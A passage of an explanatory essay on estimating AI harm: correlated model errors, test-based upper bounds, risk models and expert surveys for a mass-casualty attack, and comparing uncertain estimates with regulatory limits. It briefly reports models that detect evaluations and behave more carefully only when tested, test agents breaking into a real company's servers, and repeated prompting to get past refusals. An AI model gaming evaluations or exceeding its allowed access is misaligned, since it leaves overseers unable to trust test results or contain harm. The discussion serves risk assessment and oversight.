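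An error that recurs in every run can harm everyone who asks the same question, while errors that vary between runs spread harm more evenly over users. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) splits a model's error into bias, which repeats, and variance, which changes from run to run. The study generally took at least 30 samples per question from models released in 2025. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer. The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is mildly reassuring about errors that recur in every run, but the tests cover ordinary benchmark errors, and 30 samples would not reveal a bias that causes one injury in 100 million conversations.

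### How far models share their failures

Using several different models and taking a majority vote may not avoid shared flaws. Software engineers hoped the same approach would work for conventional programs long before language models existed. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program independently, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

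Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tested 48 programs, written by various models in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle enclosing them.

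Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. But a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of its three members share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

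Forecasting errors overlap too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding models cannot average such errors away. If *N* models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

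(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows. In one experiment, seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios. The variance in behaviour that the models' responses to mispricing did not explain was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010.

It is less clear how to choose models that fail differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but Ross and colleagues found no significant effect. Both found that more capable models have more in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their answers together. They also compared the models' wrong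 answers on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, overlap averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore roughly halve the overlap beyond chance.

These figures give a regulator good reason to reject a safety case that multiplies two models' failure rates as if the failures were independent. But none of them measures the correlation between injuries as rare as Harm A, because researchers can measure overlap only on questions that models often get wrong.

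### How small risks accumulate

In the worked example, the limit for Harm B, the attack that kills at least 1,000 people, is 1 in 10,000 a year. If 100 models each carry exactly that risk, independently, the chance of at least one attack in a given year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. Over 30 years it is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%, even if every developer complies with the limit every year.

This result changes if the models' risks are not independent. Suppose the 100 models share a weakness, so that in any year either all of them enable an attack or none does. The chance of any attack in a given year falls to 1 in 10,000, or 0.3% over 30 years, but a year with an attack brings 100 of them. The expected number of attacks is still one per century. A regulator who looked only at the chance of at least one attack would wrongly conclude that the shared weakness had made the world safer.

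### What a clean record shows

Ten years of use without a Harm B attack is very weak evidence that a model is safe, though its developer will probably cite it. A model exactly at the limit has a 99.9% chance of ten years without an attack (0.9999¹⁰), and a model at ten times the limit has a 99% chance (0.999¹⁰). If the regulator initially thought the two models equally likely, ten years without an attack should lower her probability that she is dealing with the more dangerous one from 50% to 49.8%.

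Records from many models provide more evidence. With 100 independent models, the chance of a decade without any attack would be 90% if all were at the limit and 37% if all were ten times over it. Ten years without an attack would therefore still not rule out that the entire industry was exceeding the limit tenfold.

For Harm A, the chance of a clean record depends heavily on the pattern of failure. If failures are independent and occur at the stated rate, a year without injuries is practically impossible, so observing one would prove that the rate was lower. If failures come from a shared flaw, there is a 90% chance of ten years without an injury, so the developer cannot use her clean record to rule out such a flaw.

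### Whether attackers count as chance

The figures for Harm B treat attacks as random, although attackers choose their targets and methods. As with a coin toss, treating the outcome as random is a modelling choice. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee let modellers choose the representation that best fits their needs. By this standard, an analyst may treat attacks as random if doing so gives useful predictions.

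The total harm from petty fraud is probably steady enough to forecast, as insurers forecast burglaries, because thousands of unrelated swindlers make their own decisions. An attack by one of a few determined groups is harder to forecast because the groups respond to whatever the developer does. Suppose the yearly chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000, and a new filter blocks 90% of known methods. If each group picked one method at random and tried it once, the filter would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000. If the groups keep trying until they find a method the filter doesn't block, the chance may hardly fall.

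Attackers can also exploit the variation between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same kind of response (refusal, partial help or full help). Some of these changes were errors by the model that classified the responses, and requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Still, if a model has an independent 1% chance of answering a dangerous request on each attempt, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

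AI models can also make failures coincide. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, the models brought prices closer to the true value. The researchers then showed every model the same eight comments, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When models did all the trading, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The simulation tested misinformation, not weapons, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents built on similar models also share security weaknesses, so one published method might defeat the safeguards of many products in the same week.

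An analyst can still summarise what she expects as a yearly chance of attack, provided she states which safeguards and attackers she assumed. An engineer might use the same storm frequency after a dam is altered, but the analyst cannot keep the same chance of attack when safeguards change, because attackers look for the weakest point.

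## Estimating harm when knowledge is missing

Calculations about chance start from a known rate, such as one Harm A injury per 100 million conversations. A developer about to release a model does not know its rate. She may also misunderstand how the harm comes about, for instance by assuming that attackers give up after one attempt. And the harm may come from a scenario that nobody has considered. More data of the same sort helps her estimate the rate, but it does little to correct a misunderstanding or reveal a missing scenario.

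The bomb in the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one of its two kinds of lithium would hardly take part in the reaction. Measuring the quantities already in their calculation more precisely would not have revealed the mistake.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose the developer of the invented model runs *n* independent test conversations, and none contains advice that would injure anyone. (All figures for this model are illustrative.) If the true rate of such advice is *p* per conversation, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

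A million clean conversations therefore give an upper bound of 3 in a million. At 10 billion conversations a year, that rate would mean 30,000 injuries a year, or 300 times what a limit of one in 100 million allows. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but a million conversations are too few to show that. The developer needs about 300 million clean conversations to lower the bound to one in 100 million. If one of them caused an injury, she would need about 474 million conversations in total.

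The bound means that if the rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*. A developer who had good reason to distrust the model before the tests should still distrust it more than the bound alone suggests.

The model's users hold 300 million conversations every 11 days, so real use would soon supply the missing trials, but it would put people at risk of injury. In that time, a model exactly at the limit would injure about three people, and a model at the upper bound from the million tests would injure about 900. If the developer released it to a tenth of users first, the same number of conversations would take about 110 days, giving her more time to trace injuries, which often come to light weeks after the advice.

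She can also test for dangerous answers, which are more common than injuries. Suppose that only one dangerous answer in 100 injures anyone, because most users ignore the advice or a pharmacist catches the error. She then has to show only that dangerous answers occur in fewer than one in a million conversations, which takes 3 million conversations without one. This smaller test relies on the figure of one in 100, which she cannot estimate from the conversations. If the true figure is one in ten, a model that barely passes would injure ten times as many people as the limit allows. Doctors who review the answers also make mistakes, and if they notice only half of the dangerous ones, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers doubles.

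### When tests differ from use

The rule of three applies only to conversations like those tested. A million rewordings of 1,000 questions provide much less evidence than a million independent trials, because rewordings of the same question tend to fail together. Testers may also choose the wrong mix of conversations. If they left out the languages that the invented model handles badly, they would find only half the true average rate, however many conversations they ran.

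Engineers can often calculate how a bridge will behave in a wind nobody has tested, because they designed its parts and know how those parts work together. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI developers lack this kind of knowledge about their models. An automatic procedure fits a model's billions of internal numbers to data, and methods for working out what those numbers do are still limited. Touzet and colleagues therefore doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere or interact with users and other models.

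A harder problem arises if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves more carefully as a result, because it will then look safer than it is. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, not far below the human score of 0.92. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

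Volkswagen sold diesel cars with a similar fault, which American regulators exposed in 2015. Software in the cars detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only then, so further laboratory tests would also have shown low emissions. If the invented model recognises 90% of its test conversations and never gives dangerous advice in those, only the remaining 10% are evidence about real use, and the upper bound is ten times higher than the developer thinks. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no upper bound. She can reduce the problem by testing on copies of real conversations, but she can't easily prove that she has removed it.

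Tests can also overstate how dangerous a commercial model is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, notes that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products and had given the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power. The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. These conditions are a fair reason not to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from this incident. But the servers belonged to a real company, so the test itself caused harm.

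### Breaking an attack into steps

No number of test conversations can give a rate for Harm B, the attack that kills at least 1,000 people, because a conversation is only one part of an attack. An analyst can connect test results to the harm with a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI model's properties to a harm and gives a likelihood for each step.

The method comes from nuclear engineering. According to Jackson and colleagues, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure and works forward, branching according to whether each safety system works. In both, engineers estimate the likelihood of small failures they know something about, then combine those estimates to get the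 likelihood of a large failure they have never seen.

A simple risk model for Harm B might look like this:

| Step | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously attempt an attack with the model's help each year | 1 | 0.2 to 5 |
| A group gets dangerous help past the safeguards | 10% | 2% to 50% |
| The help lets the group make a weapon it could not otherwise have made | 1% | 0.2% to 5% |
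| The weapon kills at least 1,000 people | 5% | 1% to 25% |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05, or a chance of 1 in 20,000 a year. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Groups that get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than average, so an expert who pictures an average group at the third step will choose too low a figure.

Combining the ranges takes more care than combining the middle estimates. Multiplying all the upper ends gives 1 in 32, and multiplying all the lower ends gives 1 in 12.5 million. These extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, since the analyst would have to be badly wrong in the same direction four times. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value from each range, multiplying the four values and repeating the process many thousands of times. If the errors are independent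 and each estimate is as likely to be five times too high as five times too low, 90% of the results fall between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 800. If one pessimistic expert supplied all four estimates, the errors are probably not independent and the true range is wider.

The invented limit for Harm B, 1 in 10,000 a year, falls inside this range. Which point of the range should be compared with the limit is a separate decision. Research on one step would leave much of the uncertainty in place. If a study established the third figure exactly, the range would still run from about 1 in 320,000 to 1 in 1,200.

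Steve Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to cyberattacks in 2025, using nine risk models based on the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated these quantities from AI systems' scores on two tests of hacking skill. The results suggested that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though the main source of the extra risk varied by type of attack. Such a model can show a security team where a safeguard would help most, but its totals still depend on judgement about how test scores translate into real crime.

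### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Researchers can sometimes replace a guess about one step with an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

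Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference of roughly one person in groups of about 76. Because so few people finished, this comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate effect in either direction. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

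This trial, including its figure of 1.4, leaves open whether language models help, so neither developers nor critics can cite it as proof either way. It is still better evidence than a written biology test, because a novice with excellent instructions can contaminate the cells. The results make a very large effect on novices look unlikely for the models tested. They provide little evidence about a trained biologist, who might need help with only one difficult step, or about a group with several years to practise.

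Models released in 2026 are also far more capable in general, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of them. Such a trial takes months and companies release new models several times a year, so the best evidence on this step will usually come from models that people have stopped using. An analyst who uses 2.62 as an upper bound for a 2026 model is also assuming that newer models help no more than older ones.

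### What experts estimate

Where experiments are missing, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities from people who know the subject. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave estimates anonymously, read the group's results and reasons, and could then revise their answers over two more rounds. For the risks in their own field, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

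Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to something like democracy on the scale of a civilisation. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, if governments and companies took no further measures. These are the results for the five risks they rated most severe:

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no further measures | 95% interval | With practical, cost-effective measures |
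|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. They do not show how far the experts disagreed or how wrong all of them might be. Saeri and colleagues found the widest disagreement about these catastrophic outcomes. Readers also cannot add or multiply the 24 estimates as though they were for separate dangers. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely, but these risks overlap and the experts did not estimate a combined figure.

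The definition also covers events as different as a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and a pandemic that kills a million people, so the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is not an estimate of mass death. A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between the top two levels. Saeri and colleagues add that their experts know the subject but have no track record as forecasters, and that worried people may be more willing to answer such a survey. Of the 826 direct invitations and nominations they tracked, 163 led to a completed survey.

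Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used a much stricter definition, under which AI must cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures are 2% and 10%. The estimate therefore varies at least fivefold with the speed of progress, which the experts do not know.

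The same panel considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) gave it 70%. Both groups put the chance by 2031 at no more than 25%. The Delphi figures look high by comparison. Experts in that study gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from a single category of risk by 2030, with the same financial threshold but a threshold of 1 million deaths. The difference may be partly because the Delphi study included intangible harm, but the choice of experts may explain more of it.

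Superforecasters have been less worried than experts about the worst outcomes. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes an earlier tournament in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave it 3%. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, so an average of the two figures would not represent either group's view.

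### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Many critics think numbers like these should have no part in policy. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026, makes this case in detail. Forecasters can't estimate the risk of human extinction by AI from similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers, because there are none. Nor can they calculate it as astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, because nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and the essay argues that a government needs a better justification than that before it restricts what people may do.

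Forecasters usually earn trust by being right, but those who predict AI catastrophe cannot. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that the usual method of setting a deadline and waiting does not work well when the prediction is that everyone will die. Even for a smaller catastrophe, forecasts of 1% and 5% will both seem right if it does not happen. The online essay *We’re all going to die?* accepts such percentages as statements of personal confidence but warns that treating them like lottery odds creates an illusion of precision.

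The Breakthrough Journal essay objects to the question as well as the answers. It argues that the debate has focused too much on extinction and too little on how people might misuse AI. Its example is a 2025 study in which RAND, an American research organisation, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few warheads, although such a war might kill billions. A regulator who considered only extinction would therefore overlook a war she has strong reason to prevent.

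The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability anyway. Suppose a Harm B attack would cost society $100 billion, and a safeguard costing $10 million a year would certainly prevent it. The safeguard is worth its cost if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 10,000. A regulator who weighs only these costs and does not require the safeguard is acting as if the chance is lower, even if she has never estimated it.

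This reply is partly right, since refusing to estimate is no more neutral than refusing to set a limit. But the regulator's decision shows only whether she puts the probability above or below 1 in 10,000, and only to someone who knows her values. If she thinks an attack would be ten times as bad as assumed, the dividing line moves to 1 in 100,000. The reply therefore doesn't support any particular published figure, such as 21.5% or 0.12%.

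The critics' argument is also weaker for Harm B than for extinction, because past attacks provide some similar cases. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained chemists, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed fewer than 20 people. The case suggests that the last step in the risk model is difficult even for a well-equipped group. A regulator can also show the public a chain of four estimates with the evidence for each and let opponents challenge the weakest, which she could not do with a single percentage based on somebody's intuition.

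Another way to test forecasts of AI catastrophe is to check forecasts of smaller harms. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives. If the smaller disasters happen more often than forecast, the forecasts for larger ones may also be too low. The systems gave AI a less than 0.5% chance of causing about a billion deaths by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050. A good record on smaller losses would make these figures more believable, though a £1 billion fraud may have little in common with an event that kills a billion people.

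### Ways of expressing ignorance

The simplest way to report the result of a risk model is as a single probability. For the invented model, this would be the average of all the simulation results, about 1 in 3,000 a year. The average is much higher than the middle estimate of 1 in 20,000 because a few very high values pull it up. It is the right figure to use for a single bet on whether an attack will happen next year.

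But another developer might report 1 in 3,000 because she has excellent data supporting that figure. A regulator who sees only the number can't tell that new research could move the first developer's estimate to 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 500, but would hardly change the second's.

An interval, such as 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 800, makes the ignorance visible, but readers tend to treat its ends as firm. The ends come from the same experts as the middle, and research on judgement has repeatedly found that people's 90% ranges contain the truth much less than 90% of the time. An interval alone also does not show whether values near the middle are more likely than values near the ends.

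A probability box, or p-box, shows both chance and ignorance. Suppose the developer knows only that the invented model's expected number of Harm A injuries is between 80 and 120 a year, and that the injuries are independent. The chance of more than 100 injuries in a year is about 1% if the expected number is 80, and more than 95% if it is 120. The analyst repeats this calculation for every possible number of injuries and draws two curves, one through the lowest probabilities and one through the highest. The true probabilities lie between the curves, as long as the range of 80 to 120 is right.

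The probability box is no help in deciding whether the model will injure more than 100 people next year, because it puts the chance anywhere from 1% to over 95%. An analyst who treated every value from 80 to 120 as equally likely would report a chance of about one half, the same figure they would report if they knew the chance was one half, as with a fair coin. For more than 150 injuries, however, the chance is below 0.4% even if the expected number is 120. Not knowing the rate therefore prevents a conclusion about 100 injuries but hardly affects the one about 150, and neither the single number nor the interval of 80 to 120 makes this clear.

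P-boxes widen quickly as an analyst combines more uncertain steps, until almost any decision is consistent with them. In a p-box, a value at the edge of the range is also no less credible than one in the middle, which discards information if the analyst has any reason to prefer the middle. It seems sensible to use p-boxes where a developer has good grounds for the bounds but none for what lies between them, which is more often true of Harm A than of Harm B.

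### When the analysis may be wrong

All of these methods describe uncertainty inside an analysis. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that, for very small risks, the chance that the analysis itself is flawed may matter more. One of their main examples was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which physicists had calculated was extremely unlikely to destroy the Earth. A report that gives a chance of one in a billion really gives that chance only if its theory, its model and its arithmetic are all sound. The full probability is

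P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a consultant reports that the invented model's chance of enabling a Harm B attack is one in a million a year. The regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw. If it does, she would disregard it and go back to her earlier estimate of 1 in 1,000. Her overall probability is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1.1 in 100,000. That is eleven times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

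If the consultant refines the analysis and reports one in a billion, the total falls only from 1.1 to 1.0 in 100,000. The regulator would gain much more by having a second team repeat the work from the beginning, though two teams that read the same papers and use the same test results may well make the same mistakes.

Flaws in an analysis can also make a risk look too large, but when the reported risk is one in a million, an overestimate can be off by at most one in a million, while an underestimate can be off by far more. If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, for example, the report was too low by almost 1 in 1,000. It is harder to answer the objection that the 1% and the 1 in 1,000 are themselves guesses, which no one can check like a sum. Still, using them at least requires the regulator to state how far she trusts the report, and auditors could improve on the 1% by recording how often they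 find serious errors in similar analyses.

By the same argument, no analysis could show that an AI system meets the Dutch rule extended to human extinction, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be far larger than the limit.

### Scenarios nobody has listed

A risk model covers only the scenarios included in it. The four steps for Harm B assume a group that sets out to build a weapon. They leave out an AI agent that disables a hospital network while carrying out an ordinary task, and perhaps much else. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from a review that collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists, but even a list that long may be incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a complete list is hard to make because what an AI model can do depends on how people word their requests, which tools they connect to it and what other software it works with.

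Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a more systematic search in 2025. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They ask how each could lead to harm, both when the system performs well and when it performs badly. They also work backwards from possible harms to the features that could cause them. They then give bands of risk with written assumptions, because precise probabilities would imply more certainty than they have. This search is likely to find scenarios that a meeting of engineers would miss, but it can only combine categories that somebody has thought of.

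For common harms, the developer can use the record of past failures to estimate roughly how much knowledge is missing. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose the developer traces 200 Harm A injuries to their causes and finds 12 causes that each appear only once. The chance that the next injury has a new cause is then about 12 in 200, or 6%. The estimate relies on the model and its users staying the same, so she would have to start again after a major update.

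For Harm B there are no past injuries to sort, so the method cannot produce an estimate. The developer can instead look for near misses, such as a user who got past the safeguards but lacked the materials, or an agent that attempted something no one had asked for. She should look before release as well as after. A list of ways customers might misuse OpenAI's products would not have included the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents were still in a test and had no customers.

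## Comparing an uncertain estimate with a limit

The risk model for Harm B, the attack that kills at least 1,000 people, gave a range that includes the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. To decide whether the developer may release the invented model, someone has to specify which value from the estimate must be below the limit, such as the median, the mean or a value near the top.

Suppose the regulator asks a second team to repeat the analysis from the beginning. The team thinks the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below 1 in 100,000 a year (the median) and has a 5% chance of being above 1 in 1,000 (the 95th percentile). These figures, like all figures for this model, are illustrative. The model passes if the limit applies to the median and fails if it applies to the 95th percentile. It also fails if the limit applies to the mean, which is about 5 in 10,000, even though there is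 a 79% chance that the true frequency is below the limit.

### Why ignorance raises the mean

The team's estimate follows a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. The true frequency is as likely to be more than 100 times the median as less than a hundredth of it. Analysts often use this distribution for rare events because multiplying several uncertain factors tends to produce it.

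The curve has two parameters, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logarithms. Here μ is ln(0.00001), or about −11.5. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so σ = ln(0.001/0.00001)/1.645, or about 2.8. The limit is ten times the median, which puts its logarithm ln(10)/2.8, or 0.82, standard deviations above μ. About 21% of the distribution lies above the limit.

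To find the mean, the analyst weights each frequency e^z by the height of the bell curve at z, which is proportional to e^(−(z − μ)²/2σ²), and adds up the results. Completing the square turns the product into

e^(μ + σ²/2) × e^(−(z − μ − σ²)²/2σ²).

The second factor is the same bell curve moved to the right, so its weights still add up to one. The mean is therefore e^(μ + σ²/2), or 0.00001 × e^3.92, which is about 0.0005.

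A simpler case shows why the mean is 50 times the median. If the frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, the average is about 5 in 10,000, almost exactly half the higher value. As with errors in an analysis, there is far more room above the median than below it. The wider the range, the more the high values dominate:

| Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Chance that the frequency exceeds 1 in 10,000 |
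|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1.2 in 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 in 100,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 8.5 in 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 21% |

In the last row, there is less than a 1% chance that the true frequency is above 1 in 100 a year, yet frequencies in that range contribute 63% of the mean. The mean therefore depends heavily on the part of the curve for which the team has least evidence. To check how much this matters, the regulator can cap every frequency at 1 in 100. The mean then falls by half, to about 2.5 in 10,000, and the model still fails.

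### The case for the mean

Under standard expected-utility reasoning, a regulator should compare the mean with the limit. If an attack would be equally bad whatever its frequency turned out to be, she needs to know how likely an attack is, given everything she knows. That probability is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by how plausible each is. If 1,000 models had independent estimates like this one, and the estimates were sound, she should expect about one attack every two years. If she had approved them all because their medians were below the limit, she might have thought she was allowing at most one every ten years.

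Means can also be added across developers. If ten developers each have a mean of 5 in 100,000 a year, the expected number of attacks from all ten is 5 in 10,000 a year. Medians and percentiles don't add up like this, which makes them awkward for a regulator who wants to divide a total allowance among companies.

The main weakness of the mean, as the table shows, is that two teams can agree on everything they have evidence about and still report very different means because they assumed different shapes for the far end of the curve. A regulator who uses the mean should therefore ask how it changes with the assumed shape.

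### Percentiles and the chance of compliance

Requiring the 95th percentile to be below the limit is the same as requiring a 95% chance that the true frequency is below it. The invented model has a 79% chance of complying, so it passes if the regulator requires 75% and fails if she requires 80%.

The confidence a decision-maker requires that a risk is below the limit reflects how she weighs two mistakes. Koessler and colleagues describe this as setting the ratio of false negatives (approving a risk above the limit) to false positives (refusing a risk below it). If only these mistakes matter, requiring 95% confidence means treating a wrongful approval as 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

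Comparing a percentile with the limit works well when something breaks at the limit. In one common method for studying a loss of cooling water in a nuclear reactor, engineers run a simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and check that the metal around the fuel stays below its temperature limit in every run. If more than 5% of all possible runs exceeded the limit, the chance of all 59 staying below it would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. They care about the chance of crossing the limit because the metal may fail above it. Nothing comparable happens when the frequency of Harm B passes 1 in 10,000. An attack frequency of 1 in 100 is 50 times as bad as 1 in 5,000, but both count equally as failures under a compliance rule.

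Judging a model by its probability of meeting the limit can favor developers who know less about their model's risk. Suppose one developer proves that her model causes harm with a frequency of exactly 2 in 10,000, which is above the limit. Another thinks her model's frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, which is below the limit, or 1 in 100, which is above it. The first model has no chance of complying and the second has a 50% chance, even though the second model's mean frequency is about 25 times as high.

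*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in hiring. Under a common test, a tool treats a group unfairly if it selects its members at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. A wider spread of outcomes makes an unfair result more likely if the expected ratio between the two rates is 85%, but less likely if it is 75%. A regulator who uses a compliance rule can prevent the worst cases of this effect by also setting a limit on the mean.

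Comparing the mean of an uncertain risk estimate with a limit is sometimes a stricter test than comparing a high percentile. For a lognormal estimate, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile when that percentile is more than about 220 times the median.

### Fixed safety margins

A regulator can avoid distributions by requiring the best estimate to be a fixed factor below the limit. If the factor is ten, the invented model only just passes when the best estimate is the median, but it would have to become 50 times safer to pass when the best estimate is the mean.

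A margin can cover errors nobody foresaw. People near the Castle Bravo test who had planned for three times the predicted force would have been ready for the explosion without knowing anything about lithium. But a fixed margin stays the same however uncertain the estimate is. In the first row of the table, a median just below the limit would need a margin of only about 1.25 to bring the mean down to the limit. In the last row, it would need a margin of 50, so a fixed margin of 10 would be too cautious for the first row and far too lenient for the last.

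Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. On this advice, Harm B would get a larger margin than Harm A (serious injury from wrong medical advice). In 1981 Chauncey Starr, who had inferred acceptable risk from behaviour, proposed an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 a year for the risk to each person from nuclear power. He set the design target at least 1,000 times lower, partly to leave room for errors in the estimate. He also thought owners would want very safe plants anyway, to protect their investment. An AI developer has less of this incentive to prevent Harm B, because an attack might leave her computers undamaged.

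### Caution that grows with ignorance

A regulator can make the margin depend on how little she knows instead of fixing it in advance. The classic discussion of this attitude is *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, by the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961). In one version of his problem, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for correctly betting on the color of a ball drawn from the urn, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think black is less likely than red, but the second suggests the opposite.

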